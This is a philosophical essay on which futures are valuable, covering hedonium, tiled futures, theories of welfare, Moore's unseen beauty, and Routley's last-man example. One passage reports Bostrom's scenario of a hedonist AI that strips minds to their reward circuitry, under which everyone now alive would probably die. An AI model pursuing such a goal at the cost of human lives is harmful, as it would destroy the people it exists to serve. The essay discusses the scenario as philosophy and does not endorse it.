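# Whether aesthetic and experiential value can be a basis for the value of the future

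## How the value of a future is judged

Philosophers who write about the long-term future disagree about what would make it good. Some look to experiential value, which depends on how pleasant conscious experience is or whether it has other qualities such as novelty or awe. Others also give weight to aesthetic value, the value of things as beautiful, sublime or otherwise rewarding to perceive. The disagreement belongs to axiology, the theory of which outcomes are better than others, rather than to the theory of what people ought to do.

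A common way to test a theory of what makes a future valuable is to imagine a tiled future, one in which nearly all resources go to copies of one thing, such as a blissful mind, a perfect garden, or a single wonderful moment. Many people call such a future empty, sometimes even when their own theory ranks it highest. Whether they are right depends on a few distinctions, most of which are much older than the idea of a tiled future.

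### Good in itself, and good for someone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses the example of helping a neighbour in need. Helping is good because it meets the need, and meeting the need may be good because it pleases the neighbour. We can then ask why pleasing the neighbour is good, and so on, but the chain has to stop at something that just is good. That thing has intrinsic value, the value a thing has in itself and not through what it leads to. Things earlier in the chain have instrumental value, because they help to bring about something else worth having.

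In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore proposed testing whether a thing has intrinsic value by imagining it in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would still be good. He found it incredible that anyone thinking clearly could conclude that only pleasure passes this test. In 1912 he argued that if only pleasure were intrinsically good, a world containing nothing else would be better than one with slightly less pleasure that also had love, knowledge, moral qualities and delight in beautiful things. Several of the cases about uniform futures are larger versions of this comparison.

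Intrinsic value is also distinct from welfare, which is how well things go for an individual. Health is good for John, but if John is a villain, one can deny without contradiction that his good health makes the world better. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a world that contains a stunning Vermeer and nothing else. If that world has value, it is not value for anyone, and the painting does not benefit from being serene.

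Welfarists hold that welfare is the only value, so for them the Vermeer world is worth nothing. At the other extreme, Moore thought that "good for me" made no sense as a separate idea, because it could only mean that my pleasure is good or that my having it is good. The dispute remains open. Abma's *Good-For and Good-Simpliciter* sets out three possibilities: all ultimate value is value for someone, all of it is impersonal, or both kinds exist. A future of unseen gardens can be good in itself only if some value is impersonal.

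### Three accounts of welfare

Theories of well-being differ on what makes a life go well for the one who lives it. Hedonism is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect how well a life goes. On a preference account, a life goes better the more the individual gets what they want. On an objective list account, goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty improve a life beyond the pleasure they bring.

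Some views fit awkwardly into this scheme. A few philosophers agree with hedonists that only conscious states can benefit anyone, but deny that pleasantness is the only thing that makes those states valuable. This position suits someone who prizes awe or novelty for its own sake better than hedonism does. The complexity of value thesis holds that what humans value has many separate parts and that no short description can capture it. The thesis fits most easily with an objective list, though a preference account can accommodate it if the individuals concerned want many things.

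In ordinary life it seldom matters which account is right. If an aunt pays for cello lessons for a girl who longs to play, the girl enjoys playing, gets what she wanted, and comes to understand music, so the aunt has done well on all three accounts. According to *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the future might go well, the accounts happen to agree now but need not always. Most help consists of things like money, education or health, which are useful on almost any view of a good life, and the objective goods that people say they want usually feel good too.

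Unlike the girl's mind, a digital mind could be designed from scratch, and *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers what each account would favour in its design. Evolution limits human pleasure through hunger, which regulates the enjoyment of food, and through boredom and tolerance, which reduce the enjoyment of anything repeated. On a pleasure account, an engineer could leave out those limits, and the mind could enjoy the same note on the cello for ever. A preference account is easier to satisfy, because the engineer could give the mind a single wish, that someone press a particular red button at least once, and then press it. An objective list account would favour a mind more like the greatest musician who ever lived, with friendships and an understanding of music beyond the human range.

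The three designs have very little in common. The button mind may feel nothing, since, as Shulman and Bostrom note, one can attribute preferences to a machine without assuming that it is conscious. The blissful mind understands nothing. The musician probably takes a lot of resources to run, and a hedonist would rather use them to run a crowd of blissful minds. According to Forethought, it could be a moral catastrophe if a civilisation filled space with "happiness machines" when autonomy and growth were what mattered, or if it devoted everything to rich and striving lives when only happiness mattered.

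### Where aesthetic value lies

Philosophers of art have a parallel disagreement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Experience* covers theorists on both sides. Some hold that aesthetic value lies in the object, so the Vermeer is beautiful whether or not anybody looks at it, and looking is only how a person finds this out. Others hold that the value lies in the experience of someone attending to the painting, so the painting would have no aesthetic value in a world without viewers.

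The difference matters when an object has no viewers, or when people have the experience of viewing an object that doesn't exist. It has no consequences in a normal gallery, where the painting and the visitors are both present.

### From lives to whole futures

Ranking futures requires both an account of welfare and a rule for combining the welfare of different lives. The simplest rule is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains a greater sum of welfare. The introductory article *Population Ethics* gives the formula for this sum as N × Q, the number of individuals times their average welfare. A world of 100 people at level 10 contains 1,000 units, as does a world of 200 people at level 5, so the total view ranks them as equally good. The same arithmetic leads to what Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that for any world of excellent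 lives there is a better world with a large enough population in which no life is more than barely worth living.

On the total view, each life adds its own welfare to the sum whatever the other lives are like, so the billionth copy of a life adds as much as the first. If resources are fixed, the best plan is to find whatever yields the most welfare per unit of resources and make as much of it as possible. Using average welfare instead doesn't avoid this result either, because the average is as high as it can get when everyone is a copy of the person with the best life.

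For most of history, no society faced a clean choice between welfare and variety, because nobody could copy a person and institutions that tried to force people to be alike tended to lower welfare. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which proposes a new theory of value, argues that the prospect of digital minds changes this. A civilisation that could build such minds could search for the most efficient design, copy it exactly and run it in enormous numbers. The best-known candidate for what it would make is hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources.

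The other reason is scale. *No Easy Eutopia* estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to resources, and the other galaxies are put to no especially good use, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. A future with a few splendid and varied worlds, and not much elsewhere, would then have almost no value compared with a tiled one.

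### Four complaints about a tiled future

People who call a tiled future empty may mean any of four things, and a reply that answers one may not answer the others.

They may mean that it leaves out goods, containing bliss, say, but no knowledge or friendship. How much this lowers the future's value depends on how goods combine. Suppose there are five goods, and a future scores 1 on four of them and 0.1 on the last. If its value is the average of the scores, it gets 0.82, a fairly small loss. If its value is the product of the scores, it gets 0.1. Forethought uses a toy model that multiplies factors to explain how a single flaw could ruin an otherwise splendid future. With five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 and the average value of the future is about 0.03. A hedonist will reply that happiness is the only factor, so nothing is missing.

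Or they may mean that it repeats. What repeats can be rich, such as a whole life with love, discovery and music in it, run a trillion times. The repetition makes no life worse on any of the three accounts of welfare, because each measures how a life goes for the person who lives it, and the last copy is doing as well as the first. (Repetition within one life is easier to object to, at least on a preference account, if the person wants a change.) An objection to the copies therefore has to be about the world as a whole. The usual objection is that variety has value, so that, other things equal, a world with many kinds of excellent lives or experiences is better than one with a single kind.

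A different worry is that the experiences correspond to nothing real. A mind may seem to itself to have friends and a garden when it has neither. Its experiences can still be endlessly varied, and from the inside nothing is missing. For a hedonist, only the experiences matter, so the absence of real friends and a real garden takes nothing away from the value of that life. On a preference account, the value depends on what the mind wanted. A woman who wants to write a great novel does not get her wish by hallucinating that she has written one, but a mind that only ever wanted the sensation of writing does get its wish that way.

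The remaining complaint is that there is no one for whom the future is good. A galaxy full of real gardens, no two alike, but with no conscious beings would face this complaint, though not the complaints about repetition or illusion. Hedonists will press it hardest, while someone who places beauty in the object can answer that the gardens are good anyway. In a more radical version of the complaint, some philosophers hold that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for someone, and that existing cannot be better for a person than never having existed. Together these claims imply that adding a happy life, however good, does not in itself make the world better. This counts against a trillion varied and excellent lives as much as against a trillion copies, so it is no special objection to tiling. From here on, the complaint means only that the future contains no subject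 whose life could go well.

Each of the nine cases that follow will have to face all four.

### What a thought experiment can show

The cases are thought experiments. The author holds everything fixed except one feature, works out what a theory implies, and compares this with what seems true on reflection. A clash counts against the theory but does not refute it. No firmer kind of evidence is available because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, every theory of welfare, including hedonism, ultimately rests on reflective judgement. Such judgements can still be mistaken, and a hedonist's best defence is to explain why those that count against hedonism are wrong.

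Boredom may distort judgements about a future in which one moment repeats without end. People picture themselves sitting through the repetition and getting restless, although the example stipulates that the mind in it never does. *The Saturation View* includes a version without boredom, in which the choice is between reliving the best possible experience for ever, never tiring of it, and living through a wide range of wonderful ones. The paper argues that most people would still choose the range. That is a guess about readers, unsupported by any survey, and people who try to imagine an eternity without boredom may not succeed.

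The scale of the future also makes its value hard to judge. People cannot picture a billion lives, let alone 20 billion galaxies, and many philosophers argue that they have a poor grasp of how small amounts add up. The feeling that a vast quantity of mild pleasure can't be worth much may come from failing to add up the small amounts. Considering only ten lives helps a little, but if variety has value, that value might be slight among ten lives and large among a trillion.

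People also imagine themselves in worlds that don't include them. *Population Ethics* suggests that readers who compare two populations imagine being members of them, and so favour the one in which they would rather live. This is even harder to avoid with beauty. People naturally imagine a Vermeer that nobody sees by picturing it, and any pleasure this gives them can influence their judgement.

The usefulness of variety can also distort the judgement, though less obviously. In the actual world, variety helps people explore and learn, and it is a sensible hedge for anyone unsure what has value. Someone who prefers the varied world may be applying these habits of thought to an example where variety serves neither purpose. Forethought considers both explanations and concludes that a sense of loss remains after allowing for them, but this will persuade mainly those who feel that loss.

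In replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, the philosopher William MacAskill accepts that a number of people think the uniform world is the best possible future. He asks them whether they would want variety within their own lives if they could live for an extraordinarily long time and choose what to experience. If they would not, the example won't persuade them, and an argument for variety would have to start from something else.

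## A universe converted into hedonium

Hedonium is the tiled future with the most explicit argument in its favour. The argument has five premises:

1. Hedonism is the correct account of welfare.
2. The total view is the correct way to rank outcomes.
3. A civilisation can reach only a fixed amount of matter and energy, and what it spends on one thing it can't spend on another.
4. Some arrangement of matter produces more pleasure, net of pain, per unit of resources than any other arrangement.
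5. The civilisation can copy that arrangement exactly, as often as its resources allow, and every copy feels as much pleasure as the first.

It follows that the best future within the civilisation's reach is one in which it turns everything it can into copies of that arrangement.

Suppose the civilisation can use a million units of energy each year. Suppose also that a rich life, with friends, work and music in it, uses 1,000 units a year and contains 100 units of pleasure, while a simple mind that feels only a steady pleasure uses 1 unit and contains 10. The civilisation could then support 1,000 rich lives, containing 100,000 units of pleasure in total, or a million simple minds, containing 10 million.

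The simple minds have a hundred times as much pleasure in total, although each is only a tenth as happy as a person with a rich life. The total view would not keep even a few rich lives, because each uses energy that could run 1,000 simple minds, which would have 10,000 units of pleasure between them instead of 100. Someone who thinks friendship and music have value beyond pleasure can add a bonus for them, but it must exceed 9,900 units per life, 99 times the pleasure in the life, to change the conclusion. Rejecting hedonism is therefore not enough to escape it. Rejecting the total view might be enough, since an average view would favor the rich lives, which have 100 units each against 10 for the simple minds.

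The conclusion also depends heavily on premise 4, which leaves open whether the most efficient arrangement is small or simple. In the example above, a hedonist would fill the universe with rich lives if each contained more than 10,000 units of pleasure. Nobody knows the real figures, and as the essay *illusionists should try to build hedonium* points out, nobody has a blueprint for hedonium. The premise also assumes that all pleasures fall on one scale. Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, finds intuitions both for and against this, and tries to reconcile them by treating pleasure and pain as opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary.

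### Utilitronium, orgasmium and hedonium

The word "utilitronium" is older than "hedonium." The wiki of the discussion site LessWrong (2010) defined it as matter arranged for maximum utility, by analogy with computronium, which is matter arranged for maximum computing power. What counts as utility depends on the goal, so for a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips. The entry adds that no homogeneous arrangement of matter would be best for more complex values, so utilitronium can't be the aim of anyone who accepts that value is complex.

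By January 2011 contributors to the wiki were also using "orgasmium" for a uniform substance with limited consciousness in a constant state of bliss. One objected to treating the word as a synonym for "utilitronium", because utilitronium need not feel anything. According to the LessWrong entry, some people welcome the prospect of orgasmium, while others cite its undesirability as evidence that human values don't all reduce to happiness. Hedonists will not accept that evidence, because they deny that the prospect is undesirable.

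According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry, Carl Shulman coined the word "hedonium". His *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) paired it with "dolorium", computronium that yields the most pain per unit of energy. He argued that if a civilisation spent even a modest share of a galaxy's resources on either, all human and animal life would be negligible in a hedonist's total. He assumed by default that the two are equally efficient, so even weak benevolence would make the total positive by producing somewhat more hedonium than dolorium. Knutsson replied that pleasure per joule leaves out the resources needed to design and build the hardware, which might be lower for pain. The budget in premise 4 must likewise cover building the hardware as well as running it.

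In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might save computing power. It could simulate only a mind's reward circuitry and leave out memory, perception, language and planning. It could also replace common computations with a lookup table, or let many minds share most of their machinery. Bostrom added that simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone now alive would probably die.

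David Pearce, a philosopher who has argued since 1995 for abolishing suffering through biotechnology, is often associated with the "utilitronium shockwave", in which self-replicating probes spread at close to the speed of light and convert matter into utilitronium. He thinks classical utilitarians are committed to bringing this about, but he isn't one. In Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), an interview, he describes himself as a negative utilitarian, for whom preventing suffering is all that matters ethically. On that view, there is no duty to replace a blissful civilisation with a more blissful one.

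Pearce wants a world of "gradients of bliss", in which minds are always happy but become more or less so as circumstances change. Pearce (2019) argues in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* that intelligence depends on this variation, because a mind that gets the same reward whatever happens has nothing to learn from. If he is right, hedonium cannot maintain itself, and some of the available resources have to go to whatever maintains it.

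Pearce also suggests why almost no one finds the idea appealing. People expect to lose themselves in it, and the bliss that replaced them wouldn't be theirs. He answers that few people complain of losing their sense of self during an orgasm, or wish it were shorter. But an orgasm is a brief part of a life they return to, and they can want it to last longer without wanting it to replace everything else.

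His other example is more useful. Most people would not mind if a rock on the far side of the moon became utilitronium. This separates an objection to destroying what exists from an objection to hedonium. *What I did in the hedonium shockwave*, a short story by Ozymandias, is narrated by a six-year-old who looks forward to the wave while the adults around her grieve. One reader commented that a universe of optimised experience is still clearly better than one of quadrillions of people with wonderful lives, but that converting anybody by force would be wrong. That position is consistent, because the argument for hedonium is about which outcomes are better, not what anyone may do to bring them about. Bostrom and Pearce would both spare an island of ordinary civilisation, though Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, doubts that someone who gives great weight to a hedonist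 morality could spare even one galaxy.

To judge hedonium itself, then, it is best to imagine that the matter was lifeless to begin with.

### From an ordinary life to a blank wall

A defender of hedonium can also start from an ordinary life and change one thing at a time. The defender argues that people resist each change because they confuse what they value with something that usually accompanies it. Their mistake would be like that of a man who has only seen one-dollar bills and picks the taller of two piles of money, even though the shorter one is made of hundreds.

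The first change is to the species. In a million years our descendants may no longer be human, but we would still care about them if they were conscious and happy. This seems right, and it shows that a good future needn't contain humans. But these descendants still have lives, so the example leaves open whether a future without lives could be good.

Many people prefer variety, choosing five seconds on a beach followed by five seconds at a waterfall over ten seconds on the beach, even when every second is equally pleasant. The defender of hedonium suspects that they imagine a small burst of excitement at the waterfall and add it to a total that already includes it. This is a fair concern, but ten seconds is too short for anyone to learn something, finish something or miss anyone, so the example can't show that those things have no value over a lifetime.

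Then the defender compares a fairly happy middle-class life with an equally long one spent in a chair, staring at a blank wall, in the greatest possible bliss at every moment. The second is supposed to be preferable almost by definition, because the defender measures how good a moment is by how readily someone would choose to live it again. But this measure can mean two things, and neither settles how to rank whole lives. If people rank moments by everything they care about, a moment with a daughter may rank high partly because she is really there, and the man in the chair cannot have that moment. If they rank moments only by how pleasant they feel, he can have the highest-ranking ones, but concluding that he has the better life then assumes hedonism, which the example was meant to support.

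The last change replaces the man with a simulated unit of bliss and copies it across the universe. To justify adding the copies up, the defender argues that a complete description of the conscious states in a world covers everything in it that could matter, so relations between experiences, such as variety, can add nothing. The premise is a bold claim about consciousness, but even if we grant it, the conclusion doesn't follow. A complete description of the experiences in a world also settles whether they differ and whether one is a memory of another, just as a complete description of the coins in a box settles whether they are all alike. These are facts about experiences, and someone can care about them without believing in anything beyond experience.

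### Pleasure without lives

At present only humans and other animals feel pleasure, so anyone who wants more pleasure in the world has to improve lives or create them. Some critics of hedonism argue that technology could produce pleasure without doing either. A programmer might simulate the moment a man's girlfriend accepts his proposal without simulating the years that led up to it. Or the most efficient pleasure might be that of an excitable butterfly on a marigold.

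Friendship would probably be among the first things eliminated. If 1,000 simulated people all know one another, each needs a model of the other 999, which makes 999,000 models. A thousand simulated people living alone need none of these models, and an engineer who can set their mood directly can make them just as happy. Anyone who pictures a hedonist utopia as a crowd of cheerful people talking to one another is assuming that conversation produces enough pleasure to justify the computation it requires.

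A hedonist may reply that the link between pleasure and happy lives will hold, because pleasure requires consciousness and consciousness may require plans, desires and a sense of time. That may be true, but suppose pleasure needed none of these things. Someone who would then lose interest in hedonium valued happy lives, and valued pleasure only as a measure of them. National income may similarly be a good measure of prosperity, but only while the two rise and fall together.

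Alternatively, the hedonist could count only pleasure that belongs to a life. This excludes the butterfly, but it may also exclude the pleasures of some real animals. The hedonist would also have to explain why being part of a life matters, and the obvious explanations rely on love, achievement or understanding, which hedonists don't consider valuable in themselves. It would be more consistent to reply that lives are valuable only as a way of producing pleasure, and that we are attached to them because we have never encountered pleasure anywhere else.

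It is unclear how much value hedonium has on preference accounts. A mind that can't plan doesn't want much. But some philosophers think that a sensation is pleasant if and only if whoever has it wants to be having it. On that view, every unit of hedonium has a constantly satisfied desire. If satisfied desires add up, enough of these units would outweigh any number of people who wanted a different universe.

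### Who the pleasure is good for

Critics of utilitarianism have long complained that it treats people as mere receptacles for pleasure, and hedonium is about as minimal a receptacle as possible. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Value Receptacles* distinguishes two kinds of utilitarian. A "utility fundamentalist" takes the value of pleasure as basic and cares about experiences without caring who has them. A welfarist, in Chappell's sense, thinks pleasure is good because it is good for the individual who feels it. Suppose Bob is in pain and both come to believe, strangely, that the pain is good for him. The welfarist no longer has any reason to remove the pain for its own sake, but the utility fundamentalist still wants it gone.

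Chappell also distinguishes valuing total welfare as a single good from valuing each person's welfare separately. Someone with enough anti-venom to save one of two poison victims might feel indifferent about which to save, because total welfare will be the same either way. She would be treating the victims as interchangeable, as she might treat two tens and a twenty. Chappell thinks she should be torn, because each victim's welfare is a separate good, even if the two matter equally.

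*Constitutive Instrumentality* (Chappell 2018) quotes Seth Lazar, who calls the view under attack a straw man. The total is just the welfare of individuals taken together, so anyone who values the total already values their welfare. Chappell's example of a foot massage suggests, in reply, that someone can value a sum without valuing each part separately. He doesn't care which foot gets the massage, because he values the overall pleasure, and the pleasure in either foot matters only as part of that.

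Chappell is defending utilitarianism, and none of this changes the fact that a million simple minds contain more pleasure than a thousand rich lives, whether or not each mind's pleasure is a separate good. But a welfarist needs there to be someone for whom the pleasure is good, and the efficiencies Bostrom describes make it hard to say whether there is. If a billion brief moments of bliss share most of their machinery and leave no memory, they might belong to a billion individuals, or one, or none. If there are none, the welfarist finds no value there, while the utility fundamentalist still counts every moment. The hedonist can answer that there is no feeling without someone who feels it, and that a patient with no memory can still be hurt. This reply is plausible and answers the complaint that the future is good for nobody, though the person or mind it is good for exists only as long as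 the feeling does.

These minds are also hard to value as individuals, because none of them exists when the decision is made. Chappell concedes that we can't want a merely possible person to exist for that person's own sake, but he thinks we can still tell such people apart. If Bill and Max might each have a child, a world with only Bill's child lacks something that a world with only Max's child has. He is less sure that we can do this for the hundredth child born in the year 2500. Copies of hedonium are a harder case, because Bill's child and Max's child would at least be different people, and it is difficult to see how anyone could be torn between two identical copies. Chappell's reply, which concerns merely possible people in general, is that if they really are interchangeable, every moral theory has to accept that.

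### What "pleasure is good" commits anyone to

Nearly everyone agrees that pleasure is good. As Pummer (2017) notes, most people who believe in several basic goods accept that pleasure is one of them, and disagree with hedonists only about whether there are others. Critics of hedonism say that "pleasure is good" can mean two things. The first is that pleasure is unobjectionable in itself and that people often come to want it. The second is that more pleasure is always better, that no state without pleasure is worth having for its own sake, and that anyone who is not moved by some pleasure is making a mistake. The argument for hedonium needs the second claim, but people broadly agree only on the first.

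Some hedonists think introspection can support their view. Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, argues that pleasure and goodness are conceptually connected, so that to feel pleasure is already to be acquainted with something good. Others add that moral opinions vary so much that we should distrust every source of them except introspection on pleasure. Even if both points are correct, examining a pleasure can't reveal that nothing else has value, or that a trillion pleasures are better than a billion. I may learn from looking at a lemon that yellow is bright, but not that no other colour is. And if we distrust all our other moral opinions, we should conclude that we don't know whether there are other goods, which is a weaker claim than hedonism.

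People who examine the same feeling also reach different conclusions. Someone may enjoy pleasure as much as anyone and still not want to work hard for a million years of it. Hedonists explain this in several ways. Shulman argues that our experience is a poor guide to how intense pleasure could be. An animal loses far more reproductive success by dying than it gains from a single mating, so evolution may have made the pain of a deadly injury stronger than the pleasure of sex, but an engineer would not have to keep that imbalance. A commenter on *What I did in the hedonium shockwave* suggests that we distrust pure pleasure because the nearest thing to it we know is heroin. The commenter adds that the sense of meaning is itself a feeling, and that anyone who can engineer bliss can engineer meaning too.

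The point about intensity is a good one and should make anyone less confident about how hedonium would feel. But the critics can accept that it would feel wonderful, or even meaningful. They doubt that how it feels is all that counts, and a stronger feeling is no evidence about that.

### Hedonium made of music

A hedonist can say that people who resist this future are picturing the wrong thing. They hear "maximum pleasure" and think of a drugged stupor, though the best experiences they know are nothing like that. Bostrom's *Letter From Utopia* lists a melody that takes hold of the heart among life's highest moments. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of his *Deep Utopia* reports his advice not to dismiss perfect bliss, which might feel like walking through the woods at sunrise with the joy of a first child's birth and the ecstasy of St Teresa. If experiences of beauty are among the most pleasant,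 hedonium might consist of them. A universe full of people hearing the Goldberg Variations properly for the first time sounds much less empty than a universe of glowing dust.

Whether hedonium would contain any music depends on how much pleasure a listener gets per unit of energy. To follow a fugue, a listener has to remember the theme, recognise it when it returns in another voice, and anticipate how it will develop. Memory and perception are among the faculties that Bostrom's AI leaves out. Suppose a mind that has these abilities uses 50 units of energy and gets 100 units of pleasure. The million units of energy available would then support 20,000 listeners, who would enjoy a total of 2 million units of pleasure, compared with 10 million for the simple minds. Each listener would have to get more than 500 units of pleasure from the fugue for hedonium to include it.

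A hedonist might object that the pleasure of a fugue can't be separated from the music, because it is a way of hearing the music rather than a separate feeling the music causes. This fits Moen's idea that pleasure is a dimension along which experiences vary, which may make it rather like loudness, which always belongs to some sound. Hedonium would then have to be an experience of some kind, but not necessarily an experience of anything beautiful. Pearce remarks that orgasmic bliss isn't about anything, so there seem to be intense pleasures with very little content, and the engineer would choose whichever took the fewest resources to produce.

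Suppose, though, that minds listening to a fugue did turn out to be the most efficient way to produce pleasure. The future would then contain something that many objective list theorists value, and minds that can follow a piece of music are easier to regard as individuals than flickers of bliss are. But it would contain only one performance, heard in the same way each time. The listeners could also be mistaken in a way that simple bliss can't, because they would seem to hear a harpsichord in a universe that has none. And if an engineer found a way to produce the same amount of pleasure with fewer resources, the hedonist would have to recommend replacing every listener, and wouldn't count the end of the music as a loss.

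## Gardens and landscapes that no one will ever see

The reverse of hedonium would be a future full of beautiful things with nobody to enjoy them. Suppose a civilisation sends out machines to turn dead planets into gardens, then dies out before anyone can visit one. A hedonist would say the effort was wasted because the gardens contain no pleasure, and many people who reject hedonism would agree. The best-known argument that unseen beauty has value comes from G. E. Moore, who seems to have abandoned it within ten years.

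### Two worlds without observers

Moore was answering Henry Sidgwick, a leading utilitarian of the previous generation. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick argued that nothing seems good on reflection unless it is related to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling. People call scenery good because it is beautiful, but he thought no one would consider it rational to produce natural beauty that nobody could contemplate. He granted that an artist may make beautiful things without thinking about who will look at them, but he thought this reasonable only if the work added to human happiness or excellence.

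Sidgwick argued in a footnote that a theory meant to guide action has to identify which parts of the universe could be better than they are, and he saw no ground for ranking one stretch of lifeless matter above another without reference to conscious beings. Someone might look on the whole universe as good, as the Creator does in Genesis, but that view doesn't identify what could be better.

Moore thought he could produce such a ranking. He and Sidgwick both accepted some version of utilitarianism, as Skelton explains in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development*, but they had conflicting theories of value. In Chapter III of *Principia Ethica*, Moore asks the reader to imagine the most beautiful world possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in such exquisite proportions that nothing jars, and then the ugliest world possible, a single heap of filth. No human being has ever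 seen or ever could see either world. Moore thought that it is better for the beautiful world to exist, and that anyone who could bring about one or the other should choose the beautiful one.

He admitted that nobody is likely to face this choice, and that in any real decision some effect on conscious beings would matter more. But his argument needed only one imaginable case, because if the beautiful world is better in that case, something besides conscious life has value, and beauty adds a little to the value of a world even when people are there to enjoy it.

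Readers who share Moore's preference for the beautiful world needn't conclude that unseen beauty has positive value, because the beautiful world might be better only because the ugly one is bad. If the filth is worth minus five and the scenery zero, Moore has ranked them correctly, but nobody has a reason to create scenery where there was nothing. A civilisation that plants gardens on dead planets replaces bare rock rather than filth, so the relevant comparison is between a planet of mountains and rivers and a smooth grey ball of the same mass. Many people would still choose the mountains if they had to give up nothing for them, but this preference is much weaker and therefore easier to explain away.

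The filth also provokes disgust, which protects people from rotten food and disease. But nobody is on the heap to fall ill, and dung beetles would do better there than on the mountain.

Moore soon retreated. In Chapter VI of the same book he says that the value of unseen beauty is negligible compared with the value of being conscious of beauty, and a few pages later that it may have none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), his verdict on the two worlds was among the book's most contested claims in the years after it appeared, and by 1912 he had implicitly dropped it. He then held that every intrinsic good includes some state of consciousness and every intrinsic evil includes some feeling, so the unseen mountains and the unseen heap of filth would both be neutral.

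Moore's definition of beauty may help to explain his retreat. He proposed that a thing is beautiful if the admiring contemplation of it is good in itself. An unseen garden can be beautiful by this definition, because it would be good for someone to contemplate it with admiration. Sidgwick could even use the definition to rank lifeless landscapes by how good it would be to contemplate them. But the definition makes beauty a part of something good, and a part need not be worth having on its own.

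### What a visitor adds

Moore could treat unseen beauty as nearly worthless and still rank the enjoyment of beauty among the greatest goods because of what he called the principle of organic unities. In Chapter I, he says we must not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. His example is the consciousness of a beautiful object. The object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness has little value by itself, since people are often aware of dull things. But being aware of a beautiful object has great value, more than the sum of the two.

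The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses this as *a + b + c*. Suppose that a visitor's admiration is worth 9 units, whether or not the garden she admires exists, and that the garden alone is worth 1. If she admires a real garden, the combination adds 90 units, for a total of 100. Moore insisted that the garden is still worth only 1. Crediting it with more because it belongs to a valuable whole would be like concluding that each of two stones is two. When the visitor leaves, only the garden's 1 unit remains.

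Other philosophers say instead that the garden's own value rises to 91 while someone admires it. The two versions can always be made to give the same total, and both give the empty garden a value of 1.

Some would do without organic unities. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, describes one way to do this, which is to deny that the stripped-down parts have any value to add. "Being pleased" may describe a state too thinly to settle what the state is worth, and only something fuller, such as being pleased by a particular fact, may have a value. If the same is true of awareness, a visitor's delight in this garden on this morning is worth 100, and we don't have to explain how the values of its parts add up to that. The empty garden might then be worth nothing.

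Moore's claim about the greatest goods doesn't depend on this dispute. He held that personal affection and the enjoyment of beautiful things are by far the most valuable things we know. Enjoyment in his sense requires both perceiving what is beautiful in a thing and feeling an emotion that suits it. A man might have the emotion that suits Beethoven's Fifth Symphony while hearing no notes, or hear every note and miss the melodies and harmonies, and in neither case would his state have much value. This excludes the minds in hedonium, whose pleasure might have no object. It also means that Moore's ideal world needs material things. Rocks and leaves may be worthless by themselves, but people enjoy their colour and texture, and a world without these qualities would lack some of the best things we know of.

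Moore saw no separate value in making anything beautiful. On his view, a gardener's looking at the finished garden has value, but the work of making it adds none of its own.

### The last man

Seventy years after Moore, the philosopher Richard Routley asked whether it could be wrong to destroy nature when no one would be left to see it. *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?* (1973) imagines the last man alive after the collapse of the world system. He destroys every living thing he can, animal or plant, and we can suppose he does it painlessly. Routley saw in Western ethics a principle that people may do as they please so long as they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. The last man has no other people to harm, so if he still does wrong, as Routley believed, the principle is incomplete.

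The example was meant to be about the living world rather than beauty, so it has to change before it can bear on empty gardens. A hedonist can object to killing the animals because some of them would have gone on to enjoy themselves. A revised example could remove the animals and leave the man with a walled garden of moss, maples and running water. He sets explosives to destroy it the day after he dies, so that even he doesn't lose the view. Probably fewer people will be sure that destroying the garden is wrong, and those who are sure may have several reasons.

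One explanation is that they are judging him. A man who takes the trouble to blow up a garden he will never see again seems spiteful, and spite is ugly even when it does no harm, as when someone spits on a photograph of his late mother in private. We can test this explanation by imagining that a meteorite flattens the garden instead, the day after he dies. People who no longer mind were reacting to the spite, while those who still feel that something has been lost are making Moore's comparison again, with rubble instead of filth.

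The more troublesome suspicion is that the reader imagines looking at both scenes and simply prefers a picture of wet moss and red leaves to a picture of smoke. An unseen Vermeer raises the same suspicion.

This can't be the whole explanation, because people also have to imagine a stranger's toothache in order to care about it, and nobody concludes that the toothache matters only because they imagined it. But the stranger still has a toothache after the reader stops thinking about it, whereas once the reader stops thinking about the garden, it is hard to point to anything the explosion would be bad for. We also can't repeat the test without asking people to imagine the garden. If we describe the two outcomes only as arrangements A and B of the same atoms, the preference disappears, but so does the information that one of them is beautiful. The suspicion therefore weakens the case for unseen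 beauty without refuting it.

Preference accounts allow for a third reason. Perhaps the woman who laid out the garden two centuries earlier wanted it to outlast everyone. If fulfilling a wish can benefit someone who never learns of it, and even someone who is dead, then the explosion is bad for her. Many preference theorists would reject one or both of these claims. Those who accept both can value a garden with no visitors, but only because somebody once wanted it, and would value a car park just as much if she had wanted that instead.

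### Why a garden is an unusual work of art

Gardens differ in several ways from the works that philosophers of art usually discuss. One is that a garden left alone for a century becomes a wood, whereas a painting could sit in a vault for that long and change little.

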